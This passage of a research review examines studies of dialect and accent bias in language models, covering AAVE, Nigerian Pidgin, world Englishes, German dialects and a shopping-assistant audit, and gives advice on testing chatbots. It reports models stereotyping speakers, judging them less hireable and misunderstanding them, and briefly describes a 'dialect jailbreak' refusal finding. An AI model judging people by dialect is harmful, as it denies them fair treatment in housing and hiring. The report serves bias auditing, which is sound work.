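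Such a test requires many different messages. Suppose a chatbot offers viewings to 70 per cent of people who write in SAE and 60 per cent of those who write in Pidgin. The company would need about 350 unrelated messages in each variety to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. It could probably use fewer if it matched the messages in pairs. Sending 35 messages ten times each would give the same number of answers but much less evidence about how the chatbot treats other applicants.

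## Nigerian English, other world Englishes and German dialects

The 2024 experiment left open whether models treat speakers of dialects other than AAVE fairly. Other researchers have tested English from around the world, Nigerian Pidgin and German dialects. The German results are especially useful for separating the effects of race and prestige, because speakers of German dialects and standard German mostly belong to the same ethnic group.

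### ChatGPT and ten varieties of English

In 2024 Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British and eight that they call minoritised (African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English). The models replied to the messages, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies. The study measured how a chatbot treats its users, while matched guise probing measures what a model associates with them. Only 15 per cent of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, according to a summary that Fleisig and colleagues published in September 2024. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the results describe ChatGPT's early years.

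The Nigerian messages were personal letters from the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries. Two researchers first counted ten distinctive features of each variety in about 50 messages and in GPT-3.5's replies. Replies to American messages contained 78 per cent as many of these features as the messages themselves. The figure was 72 per cent for British English, 13 per cent for Nigerian English and 2 per cent for Jamaican English. GPT-3.5 also shifted towards American spelling, even when it replied to British writers. These counts show which English the model wrote by default, but they aren't evidence of disrespect, since a Nigerian who writes to an American would not expect a reply in Nigerian English.

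At least 11 native speakers of each variety then rated replies on five-point scales. Some replies came from GPT-3.5 without special instructions, and others came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when instructed to match the writer's style and tone. The table gives the differences in average ratings for the minoritised varieties.

| Rating | GPT-3.5, compared with its replies to standard varieties | GPT-3.5 when imitating the writer, compared with not imitating | GPT-4 when imitating, compared with GPT-3.5 when imitating |
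|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 19% higher | 10% higher | 14% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Comprehension | 9% lower | 6% lower | 10% higher |

The 19 per cent difference is in the average rating for stereotyping, not in the number of replies that contained stereotypes. If replies to the standard varieties averaged 2 out of 5, replies to the others would average about 2.4.

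Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, and under that instruction it stereotyped more than GPT-3.5. Its ordinary replies might have been better or worse. GPT-4's imitations of standard English were 39 per cent more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's, so the gap between standard and minoritised varieties narrowed only because speakers of standard English fared worse.

Raters gave replies to Nigerian, Indian and Irish English particularly high scores for stereotyping. One Nigerian rater felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit", though another was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me". AAVE was the only minoritised variety whose speakers did not report more stereotyping than speakers of standard English. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have worked on AAVE in particular, but they had no evidence that it did. The two kinds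 of test can give different results, because a model could reply politely to an AAVE speaker and still associate AAVE with "lazy".

The main weakness is that both the messages and the raters differed between varieties. Nigerians rated replies to Nigerian letters, while Americans rated replies to posts on Reddit, a discussion website. If the Nigerian raters were more alert to stereotypes or used the scale differently, equally good replies could get different ratings. The recruitment website did not operate in Nigeria, so the Nigerian raters lived abroad. Asking every group to rate some of the same replies would have shown how much the raters contributed to the gaps in ratings.

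### Later studies of Nigerian English

In Agbeleoba's test of four pairs of news texts, GPT-4 scored the Nigerian versions lower for professionalism, classified their sentiment less confidently and failed to recognise some culturally specific names. Agbeleoba describes the difference in professionalism scores as significant, but even if GPT-4 had no preference, all four pairs would favour the same variety by chance in one study out of eight.

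Whether models can recognise Nigerian English affects how to interpret a good score for its speakers. A larger study, *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), tested this by asking 17 models to identify which of nine national Englishes each conversation was written in. The best models were right about 70 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, about a third of the time. Models often mistook Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British, and Canadian and Philippine English for American.

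Oh and colleagues do not single out Nigerian English for such mistakes, so models may recognise it better than some other varieties. But the shorter conversations often fitted more than one variety, and Abdullah and Orji used single sentences, which give a model even less evidence of which variety it is reading.

Models also confuse Nigerian English with Pidgin when they write. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), by Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, the linguist Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. The result began "People wey dey do research", which is Pidgin. Christian Mair and Esther Airemionkhale, two other linguists in the discussion, got similar results. These were individual prompts, not a systematic test, but they suggest that researchers who name "Nigerian English" in a prompt might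 measure a model's opinion of Pidgin speakers. Researchers who use a model to write Nigerian Standard English sentences for an experiment might also get Pidgin.

Mair calls the wider pattern a "standardisation paradox". Models writing formal English tend towards the American standard, even when asked for British English. But when asked for Nigerian or Jamaican English, they switch to text full of Pidgin or Creole. They rarely produce educated Nigerian writing, which lies between the two.

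Speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate their grammar. Oh and colleagues showed Nigerians two versions of a chatbot's replies. The first used all the grammatical features that linguists consider typical of Nigerian users, and the second used only those they consider suitable for a chatbot. The Nigerians preferred the second in 91 per cent of comparisons, which is consistent with the complaints about imitation in the ChatGPT study.

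Nigerian English can also attract suspicion for being too formal. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. An article in *The Guardian* then suggested that ChatGPT had picked up "delve" from workers in Africa, where it was common in business English. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, found that "delve into" was more common in a large collection of online news from Malaysia, Hong Kong and India than in news from Nigeria. This weakens the *Guardian*'s explanation but does not refute it, because news and business English may differ. Either way, a landlord who ignored formal enquiries because they seemed machine-written could turn away Nigerians for using the prestigious variety of English.

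### Two written forms of Nigerian Pidgin

The BBC writes West African Pidgin for readers in several countries, and volunteers write the Naija Wikipedia for Nigerians. Adelani and colleagues give "Two pesin in di car dey injured" as the BBC form of "Two persons in the car were injured" and "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto" as the Naija form. They use the name Naija only for the second form, although many people use that name for Nigerian Pidgin in general.

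To compare how well models handle the two forms of Pidgin, the researchers took 500 sentences from the Naija Wikipedia. A bilingual speaker translated them into English, and a professional translator then translated the English into the BBC form. The researchers scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters and words they shared with the human version. The table shows GPT-4o's scores and how similar the English sentences are to each form of Pidgin.

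| | BBC form | Naija |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the English sentences to the Pidgin ones | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| English into Pidgin, no examples | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| English into Pidgin, five examples | 83.1 | 54.7 |
| Pidgin into English, no examples | 83.6 | 68.9 |

GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 scored much higher on the BBC form in both directions. Adelani and colleagues conclude that generative AI "operates only based on" the BBC form. They attribute this to the amount of text online. One collection of the BBC form has about 160,000 sentences, compared with about 25,000 for Naija.

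Most of the gap between GPT-4o's similarity scores for the BBC form of Pidgin and for Naija seems to reflect how close the BBC form is to English. Leaving the English unchanged would score 73.4 for the BBC form and 51.3 for Naija, almost as much as GPT-4o scored without examples. With five examples, GPT-4o scored about 10 points above that baseline for the BBC form but only about 3 above it for Naija, so it did learn to write the BBC form more easily.

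In the other direction, leaving the Pidgin unchanged would score roughly the same 73 and 51. GPT-4o improved on that by about 10 points for the BBC form and nearly 18 for Naija, so it could evidently translate a good deal of Naija that it could not write. Spelling accounts for some of the difficulty in writing Naija. Naija editors write "sopos", "difren" and "aria" where the BBC form has "suppose", "different" and "area", so a model that chose the right words but used the BBC spellings would lose points.

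Test sets labelled "Nigerian Pidgin" vary even more than these two forms. Adelani and colleagues measured how much vocabulary Pidgin texts share with their English versions and found 13 per cent for a Bible translation, 55 per cent for translated newspaper articles and 80 per cent for the Wikipedia sentences in the BBC form. Even two Pidgin Bibles differ in spelling, as one has "Word" where the other has "Wod". A model might therefore do well on one test set and badly on another without being any better or worse at "Pidgin".

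The forms also differ in social standing. Educated Nigerians who read and write English tend to favour the BBC form, while Naija is closer to everyday speech. If an experiment used the BBC form, its Pidgin sentences would be nearer to Nigerian Standard English in prestige and wording, so the gap in scores would probably be smaller. Researchers could test both forms. A lower score for writers of Naija would be hard to attribute to their being African, since both forms are plainly West African, but it could still come from the model's unfamiliarity with Naija.

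### Misunderstanding in Pidgin, Indian and Singaporean English

Some researchers measure whether models answer questions correctly in different dialects. These tests can't detect prejudice, but they show how often a model might misread an applicant. Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain't Right*, put 100 factual questions to three models in SAE, AAVE and West African Pidgin. The percentages of wrong answers were:

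| Model | SAE | AAVE | West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| Grok 2 | 56 | 55 | 69 |

All three models did worst in Pidgin. Coggins and colleagues report that the increase in errors over SAE is statistically significant for GPT-4o mini and Grok 2, but their test treats the SAE error rates as exact, although those also come from only 100 questions. The translations may have caused part of the increase. One Pidgin question has "na pushin'" where a speaker would normally use "dey" for an ongoing action. In another, about NASA, a model mistook the exclamation "Chai" for a scientist's name. A factual question has little reason to contain an exclamation, so the translation program may have added it.

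*NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, on 100 questions about Nigerian statistics in each of five languages. The large commercial and open models still did best in English, then Pidgin, and worse in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Mistral Large 3 got 17 right in English, 14 in Pidgin and 2 in Yoruba. A three-question difference is too small to establish a gap between English and Pidgin for one model, but the order was the same across the large models.

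The size of the problem for Indian and Singaporean English depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to change the grammar of standard questions. On yes-or-no questions from Google searches, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 87.7 per cent in SAE to 85.4 per cent in Indian English and 84.6 per cent in Singaporean English. The paper's abstract gives a far larger reduction, of up to 20 per cent.

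That figure counts only questions that a model got right in SAE. Some of those right answers are lucky guesses, so the figure exaggerates the effect of dialect. For example, Gemma 2B, the smallest model, scored 34.1 per cent on a difficult multiple-choice test in both SAE and Singaporean English. Yet among the questions it had got right in SAE, its accuracy in Singaporean English was 21.6 points lower. It must have gained about as many right answers on other questions as it lost on these.

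*Invisible Filters* (2025) tested judgement rather than comprehension by having GPT-4o and Gemini act as recruiters and score anonymised job interviews, 99 from India and 95 from the United Kingdom. The Indian interviews scored lower on all four measures. However, the two groups gave different answers, and the British answers may have been better. Rewriting each answer in the other variety would separate the effect of the language from that of the content.

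### Seven German dialects

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used texts with matching meanings, starting from 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties: Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, North Frisian, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian and Saterland Frisian. GPT-4o translated the 350 texts into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers tested nine open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini.

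They chose six traits from research on how Germans see dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. Dialect speakers earn less on average than speakers of standard German and can be at a disadvantage when applying for jobs.

In the association task, the model reads about Writer A and Writer B, one of whom uses a dialect. It then assigns each of ten adjectives to one writer. Five of the adjectives fit the trait, such as "illiterate", and five fit its opposite, such as "scholarly". The bias score is

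bias = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂) + *S*₂ / (*S*₁ + *S*₂) − 1.

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of trait adjectives and opposite adjectives that the model gives to the dialect writer, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the same counts for the standard writer. If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means every adjective follows the stereotype, and 0 means there is no overall pattern.

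In one version of the decision task, the model writes short profiles of the two writers as job seekers, then recommends which of them should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. A choice that fits the stereotype counts as 1 and the opposite choice as −1, so an average of 0.5 means that three quarters of the choices fit the stereotype.

Each task produced 120 results, covering ten models, six traits, and prompts that either named the dialect or quoted it. All but 7 results in the association task and all but 3 in the decision task differed significantly from zero. When given texts in dialect, GPT-5 mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task and 0.91 in the decision task. A score of 0.91 means that it gave the dialect writer the less educated role about 95 per cent of the time.

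These scores measure how consistently a model prefers one answer, but they are a poor guide to how strong the preference is. The association task has no option for "both" or "neither", so a model that rated the dialect writer only slightly more likely to be uneducated could still choose that writer every time and score 1. Both tasks also show the model two writers together, which Kondapally and colleagues found tends to increase bias. A landlord's chatbot that read one message at a time might treat dialect speakers less harshly.

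Bui and colleagues also checked whether models were reacting to text that looked wrong. They altered about half the words in the standard German texts and compared the garbled versions with the originals. The dialect texts produced more bias than the garbled ones for every trait except friendliness, though not every difference was significant. The article's topic made little difference.

### Naming a dialect and using it

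In half of the German tests, the prompt stated that one person "writes in standard German" and the other in a dialect such as Alemannic, but included no dialect text. Bui and colleagues call the resulting bias "dialect naming bias", a form of overt bias. "Dialect usage bias", which is covert, appears when the prompt contains text written in the dialect.

Naming usually produced more bias. In the association task, the two scores differed significantly in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming scored higher in 70 per cent of those. In the decision task, they differed in 52 of 60, and naming scored higher in 88 per cent of those.

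GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern in the 2024 experiment, but the overt prompts there named a race rather than a dialect. Developers have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups, while few seem to have done the same for Bavarian speakers. A dialect label is also clearer than a text sample, which a model may only partly recognise as dialect.

A company testing its chatbot for bias could ask it about Nigerians, get a respectful answer and still miss an overt bias that would appear if the company asked about people who write in Pidgin.

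### Larger models

Four of the model families came in two sizes, which gave 24 comparisons for each task and type of prompt. The table shows how often the larger model was more biased, counting only the comparisons with a significant difference.

| | Dialect named | Dialect used |
|---|---|---|
| Association task | 14 of 19 | 18 of 20 |
| Decision task | 17 of 18 | 22 of 22 |

Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more about the world, including its prejudices. A simpler explanation is that smaller models make more mistakes. If a model sometimes confuses Writer A with Writer B, its answers become more random and its score moves towards zero, even if it has learned the same stereotype. The comparisons also come from only four pairs of models, so the result of 22 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

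Under either explanation, a company that replaced a small model with a larger one from the same family could not expect the new model to be less biased against dialect speakers. In these tasks, bias grew with model size more often than it shrank.

### Prestige without a racial divide

Neither race nor foreignness can easily explain a bias against people who write in Bavarian. North Frisian and Saterland Frisian are partial exceptions, since Frisians are a recognised minority in Germany and many linguists class Frisian as a separate language, but the results were similar for all seven varieties. The German study shows that models can be biased against speakers of a dialect even without a racial stereotype.

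Models described a person as uneducated even when the prompt only said that the person writes in Bavarian dialect and contained no Bavarian. They must therefore have learned the stereotype itself, which helps to rule out the main alternative to prestige as an explanation for the bias, that models are reacting to unfamiliar text. Unfamiliarity could still add to the bias when a model reads actual dialect.

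The models' stereotype also appears broader than some human opinions. In one large German survey, people considered both Bavarian and Saxon speakers friendlier and more temperamental than speakers of standard German, but Bui and colleagues mention a reputation for poor education only for Saxon. The models linked all seven dialects tested with a lack of education, and Saxon was not one of the seven. This suggests that the associations reflect a general ranking of standard German above dialect more than each region's particular reputation.

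A dialect can have low prestige without its speakers being disliked, so a landlord's software could conceivably rate the same speaker as a pleasant neighbour but an unsuitable tenant. The models were inconsistent about whether dialect speakers are friendly. In the association task, 9 of the 14 significant results for friendliness linked the dialect speaker with being unfriendly, contrary to what Germans say in surveys. In the decision task, the models' choices matched the surveys.

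The German result makes prestige a credible explanation for part of the bias against AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin, but it cannot show how large that part is. A model might penalise a Bavarian speaker for low prestige alone and an AAVE speaker for both low prestige and race. Comparing the German and English scores would not separate the effects of prestige and race, because the tasks used different traits and scales.

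The ChatGPT study allows a rough comparison within English. Native speakers rated the replies to Irish English, whose speakers are mostly white, among the most stereotyping, and the replies to AAVE no more stereotyping than those to standard English. A model that reacted only to race would have produced the reverse. But the replies to Irish English were also rated among the least demeaning, and those to Indian and Jamaican English the most, so the kind of harm may vary by dialect as well as the amount.

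## Whether the bias reaches model answers and decisions

Abdullah and Orji measured word probabilities, but a person writing to a landlord sees only a reply, an offer of a viewing or silence. Abdullah told Smith that ordinary tests of a model's outputs will not catch the bias. However, four other studies tested outputs for dialect or accent bias, and all of them found differences, though not every difference put dialect speakers at a disadvantage.

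### From a word's probability to a decision

Suppose a landlord's software shows a model each enquiry and asks whether to offer the writer a viewing. The model can answer only "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)),

where *z* is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". When *z* is 0, the two answers are equally likely.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Writing in Nigerian Pidgin instead of SAE lowers *z* by 0.2 for every applicant. For a typical applicant, *z* falls from 1 to 0.8, and the probability of "yes" falls from 73 to 69 per cent. If the program always writes the more probable answer, this applicant gets a "yes" in either dialect.

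The same shift can change the outcome for a borderline applicant. If *z* falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the probability of "yes" drops from about 52 to 48 per cent, and the answer becomes "no".

The effect on a large group depends on how many applicants are near that line. Suppose 8,000 applicants write in SAE and 2,000 in Pidgin, and the two groups would make equally good tenants. In both groups, *z* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1 for SAE writers and 0.8 for Pidgin writers. The model's answer is then "yes" for 84 per cent of SAE writers and 79 per cent of Pidgin writers.

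About one Pidgin writer in 19 gets a different answer because of dialect, so a tester who tried twelve enquiries, each in both dialects, would have about an even chance of seeing no difference.

A ranking preserves small differences that a yes-or-no answer hides. If the landlord has time for only 1,000 viewings, the software might offer them to the applicants with the highest values of *z*. The table shows how many of those applicants would be Pidgin writers.

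| Who gets a viewing | Pidgin writers, no dialect bias | Pidgin writers, with the shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a "yes" | 1,683 | 1,576 |
| The top 1,000 | 200 | 148 |
| The top 100 | 20 | 13 |

Pidgin writers lose about 6 per cent of their viewings under the first rule, a quarter under the second and a third under the last. The loss grows because very high scores are rare, and a small drop in a group's average removes a larger share of its highest scorers. A tool that rated applicants from 1 to 5 would hide some of the shift, because an applicant's rating would change only if the shift moved their score across a boundary between ratings.

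The example holds only if dialect affects the model's answer about the viewing. Abdullah and Orji measured associations with words such as "shady", and a model could associate Pidgin with "shady" without being less likely to offer a viewing. The hypothetical verdicts in the 2024 experiment were also comparisons of probabilities. To find out whether such associations affect a model's answers, researchers have to collect those answers.

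### Yes-or-no judgements of the same text

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam collected 144,402 annotations for the dialect experiment in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. Between January and March 2026, he tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. He used 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of angry or frustrated messages. Each pair expressed the same content in SAE and AAVE. Each prompt contained ten unlabelled texts drawn at random from both dialects, and the model answered a question about each text with 1 for yes or 0 for no.

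The table shows how much more or less often models answered "yes" for AAVE than for SAE, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question | Difference in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −68.8 | 19 |
| Hireable? | −30.5 | 19 |
| Intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 |
| Self-disciplined? | −14.8 | 16 |
| Angry? | +15.3 | 19 |
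| Toxic? | +9.1 | 18 |

These gaps are in written answers, so a tester could find them by counting replies, without access to any probabilities.

Abdullah's claim about output tests holds better for the tests that companies are likely to run. In a separate experiment, Törnberg kept the text the same and changed only the person's first name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3.1 points on average, though the gap was not statistically significant in any single model. An employer who tested for racial bias by swapping names would therefore miss a model's 30-point penalty against AAVE writers. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that auditors most often look for. That would explain the pattern, but he did not examine how any of the models were trained.

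Judgements of the person, such as whether someone is hireable or has been in prison, are better evidence of prejudice than judgements of tone, where the gaps are largest. A model that rates "ain't" as unprofessional may be reflecting a convention of American offices, however unfair the convention is. Asked whether the writer had been in prison, Llama 4 Maverick answered "yes" for none of the SAE introductions and 22 per cent of the AAVE ones. It also classified 27 per cent of the AAVE writers as drug users, compared with 0.4 per cent of the SAE writers. Törnberg had written the introductions to avoid such subjects, using remarks like "Routine suits me fine."

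A model given so little information may rely on dialect more than it would if it also had an applicant's income and references. The mixed batches may also have widened the gaps, since Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison generally increases bias. The test also used only 15 introductions, though it ran them through 19 models many times. The size of the hireability gap could therefore be quite different in a real hiring tool, but the gap had the same direction in all 19 models, which is unlikely to be chance.

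The gap for "hireable" is also less than half the gap for "professional tone". A strong association between a dialect and a trait is therefore a poor predictor of how large the gap in a decision will be.

### Stating an identity or sounding like one

Dialect speakers do not always get worse responses from models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, published in April 2026, Irti Haq and Belén Saldías of the University of Washington compared how models respond when users state their identity and when their dialect suggests it. They took the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They then asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete each one in a short sentence.

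The researchers kept the opening the same and changed what came before it. In three versions, the user gave a biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Two others had no biography and an instruction in AAVE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The AAVE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The sixth version, the control, had a plain SAE instruction and no biography. The analysis covered more than 24,000 responses.

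Qwen never refused to answer. Gemma's refusal rates were:

| Identity stated | Refusals | No identity stated | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | AAVE | 5.4% |
| White | 20.7% | Plain SAE | 4.5% |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | Singlish | 0.8% |

A user who wrote in AAVE was far more likely to get an answer than one who said he was Black. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way to get a model past its safety training). They argue that the training makes models sensitive to words for groups but not to dialect.

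The control weakens that explanation. AAVE prompts drew 119 refusals and plain SAE prompts drew 100, out of 2,201 each. Saying that one was white raised the refusal rate by 16 percentage points over plain SAE, so a large part of the increase came from adding any biography. Saying that one was Black raised it by a further 8 points, which is the part that depends on race.

Few of the refusals look like safety measures. Gemma declined outright in only 38 of the 1,743 cases counted as refusals. In the rest, it asked for the full prompt or more context. Haq and Saldías count these replies as refusals because the user still has no answer, which is reasonable for measuring whether users get help. But a model may ask for more context because a sales executive who needs help seems about to make a different request.

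Singlish had a clear advantage over plain SAE, with only 18 refusals. However, the researchers used only one wording for each dialect. The Singlish instruction, "You write one short sentence answer for this prompt can", may have been a clearer order than the SAE one. Testing several wordings in each dialect would show whether the advantage comes from Singlish or from that sentence.

When the models did answer, the content varied slightly. Haq and Saldías scored how close each answer was in meaning to the Wikipedia original, with 1 as the maximum. Answers to users who said they were Black scored 0.008 lower than answers to users who said they were white, and the gap between AAVE and plain SAE was 0.003. They also used a program that estimates how negatively a text portrays people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to AAVE scored 0.006 higher than answers to SAE, and answers to Singlish scored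 0.016 higher than answers to SAE. With thousands of responses, these differences are statistically clear, but a user would hardly notice them.

These results are compatible with covert dialect bias, because the experiment measured how well models served a user and did not test how they judged that user. Gemma could complete a sentence for an AAVE writer and still call the same person unreliable if a landlord asked. A rental chatbot could answer an applicant's questions promptly and then rank the applicant low.

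The results resemble the 2024 findings in one respect: models again reacted differently to a named group than to its dialect. When a race was named, GPT-4 responded with compliments and Gemma with evasive answers. Training that makes models cautious about named groups could produce both reactions.

### A missing "is" in a shopping assistant

The studies discussed so far tested models under experimental prompts. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, a shopping assistant that customers were already using. Rufus answers questions about the goods on Amazon's American website and app.

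The researchers started with example questions that Amazon had published. They converted these into AAVE and into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists. They also made the questions progressively less formal, first removing capitals, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. They typed all 720 resulting prompts into the app by hand and noted whether each reply was wrong and whether Rufus seemed unsure, for example by asking for clarification.

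Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in AAVE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to prompts in SAE. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors worsened the results, especially in the dialects.

Leaving out "is", which both AAVE and Singaporean English allow, caused many of the failures. Rufus normally found the answer on the product page when asked "Is this jacket machine washable?", but tended to search for other jackets when asked "This jacket machine washable?" It failed on 25 of 36 questions without "is" (69 per cent) and on 6 of 108 otherwise identical questions with it (6 per cent). The 144 prompts were probably versions of only six questions, so the exact percentages could change with other products, but the 63-point gap is too large to dismiss.

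This is a failure of comprehension and not evidence of prejudice in Rufus, but the same fault could do serious harm elsewhere. A rental chatbot might answer "This apartment still available?" with a list of other apartments, and the renter might conclude that the first one had gone and miss the chance to rent it. The fault would be easier to correct than a prejudice, since Harvey and colleagues expect that training Rufus on a few common grammatical patterns would greatly improve its answers.

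Rufus did not clearly treat SAE and Chicano English prompts differently, but the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Multi-VALUE covers relatively few features of Chicano English and left many of those prompts identical to the SAE originals. It also changes mainly grammar, so the prompts lacked much of the vocabulary that real speakers would use.

Harvey and colleagues generated their own prompts partly because they distrust the paired tweets from the 2024 experiment. They found that in more than 10 per cent of the pairs, the AAVE tweet had more common swear words than its SAE translation. Translators also had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the SAE versions more formal. The shopping questions that Harvey and colleagues generated instead avoid these differences in swearing and formality.

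Typing hundreds of questions into an app is slow, so the researchers also gave GPT-4o mini a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, and sent this imitation 1,620 prompts. It matched the real Rufus more than 90 per cent of the time on whether to give an unsure answer. That may be weak evidence of a good imitation, because two chatbots that each gave unsure answers 5 per cent of the time, to unrelated questions, would also match on about 90 per cent of all questions. The imitation had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it could not show which answers would have been wrong.

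### Scores for spoken answers

Accent can affect a model's output even when every word is the same. In the University of Washington experiment that Schlosser described in November 2026, Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores for interviews and tests than American and British speakers. A company can feed such scores directly into a ranking, and the invented rental example suggests that even a small gap would matter there.

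Although every speaker read the same script, the models may have recognized some speakers' words less accurately than others'. If a model misrecognized some of a Nigerian speaker's words, it might have scored a garbled answer. Giving it an accurate transcript along with the recording would help separate recognition errors from bias against the accent. The purpose of the test also matters, because how someone speaks is much more relevant to a pronunciation exam than to an interview about a candidate's experience.

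Other work on speech suggests that the size of the bias depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026), which tests audio models on open-ended tasks, measured how much their answers varied with a speaker's accent. In recordings of 24 people, this variation averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The same two tasks also had the highest and lowest averages in another collection of recordings. The low figure for job candidates seems at odds with the Washington result for interviews, but it doesn't show which speakers fared worse, and the two studies asked for different kinds of output. An employer could not assume from either study that a particular interview tool was fair.

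Bias in speech models may also be hard to detect. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared spoken-language models' answers to people with six accents and found the answers equally respectful in 88 per cent of comparisons. One model, LFM2-Audio, gave its most helpful answers to speakers with a Southern British accent and its least helpful to those with an Eastern European one, a difference of 0.59 points. In Qwen3-Omni the difference between accents was only 0.14 points. When another language model picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The evidence of unequal helpfulness is therefore mixed, and ratings of respect alone would not have revealed it.

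### Which harms researchers have observed

The next table separates harms found in the text models write or the scores they give from harms found only in word probabilities.

| Harm | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Calling AAVE writers less educated or less hireable | Outputs |
| Stereotyping or condescending replies to speakers of several world Englishes | Outputs |
| Wrong answers to shoppers who write in AAVE, Indian or Singaporean English | Outputs of a product in use |
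| Lower scores for interviews with a Chinese or Nigerian accent | Outputs |
| Harsher verdicts on AAVE speakers in invented trials | Probabilities only |
| Stereotypes about tenants, neighbours and roommates | Probabilities only |

The last row covers the central harm in the award-winning study. Törnberg's results make it likely that a model asked directly would also give worse answers about tenants who write in AAVE, because hiring and letting both involve judging whether a stranger is dependable. The evidence for a similar effect with Nigerian Pidgin is weaker, since none of the four output studies included it. The accent experiment included Nigerian speakers, but they read the same script as everyone else.

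Most of the harms in outputs also come from experiments in which no one's job or housing was at stake. Only the Rufus audit tested a working product, and the harm it found was a bad answer about a jacket. None of these studies measured how often a rental tool rejects real applicants who write in different dialects.

### Testing on the dialects that users speak

A company could test whether the bias reaches its own product's answers and decisions. Orji told Smith that organisations should run tests in their users' dialects "before deployment and not after a complaint". Complaints may take a long time to arrive, since applicants who hear nothing back seldom know why.

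The method that Harvey and colleagues used on Rufus requires only sending messages and reading the replies, so both a tenants' group and the company could use it. The tester first collects realistic enquiries, ideally from speakers of each dialect, then sends matching versions to the chatbot and compares the replies.

The outcomes to compare depend on the product. For a rental chatbot, the tester might record whether it answered the question, whether it offered a viewing and whether it asked for extra documents. Counting rude replies would probably reveal little, because a chatbot can misunderstand a question and still answer politely.

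Borderline applicants are the most informative to test. In the invented rental example, a shift of 0.2 changes the answer only for people the model was already close to rejecting. A tester who gave every fictional applicant a high income and perfect references might get "yes" in every dialect and miss the bias. Varying the income until the chatbot's answers were evenly split would make a small dialect effect much easier to see. If the product ranks people, the tester should compare their positions in the ranking, since two applicants can both pass and still be hundreds of places apart.

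Totals can also hide a bias. In this invented example, a company manages two buildings and receives 200 enquiries in each dialect:

| | SAE writers offered a viewing | Pidgin writers offered a viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Building A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Building B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Pidgin writers do worse in both buildings, but the totals are equal because more of them applied to the building that offers more viewings.

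A study of the hiring tool pymetrics found a similar pattern for race rather than dialect. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities because they looked at outcomes in aggregate, according to General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*. A Stanford-led team instead compared the groups within each position and calculated that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected group.

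## Where the bias arises and what reduces it

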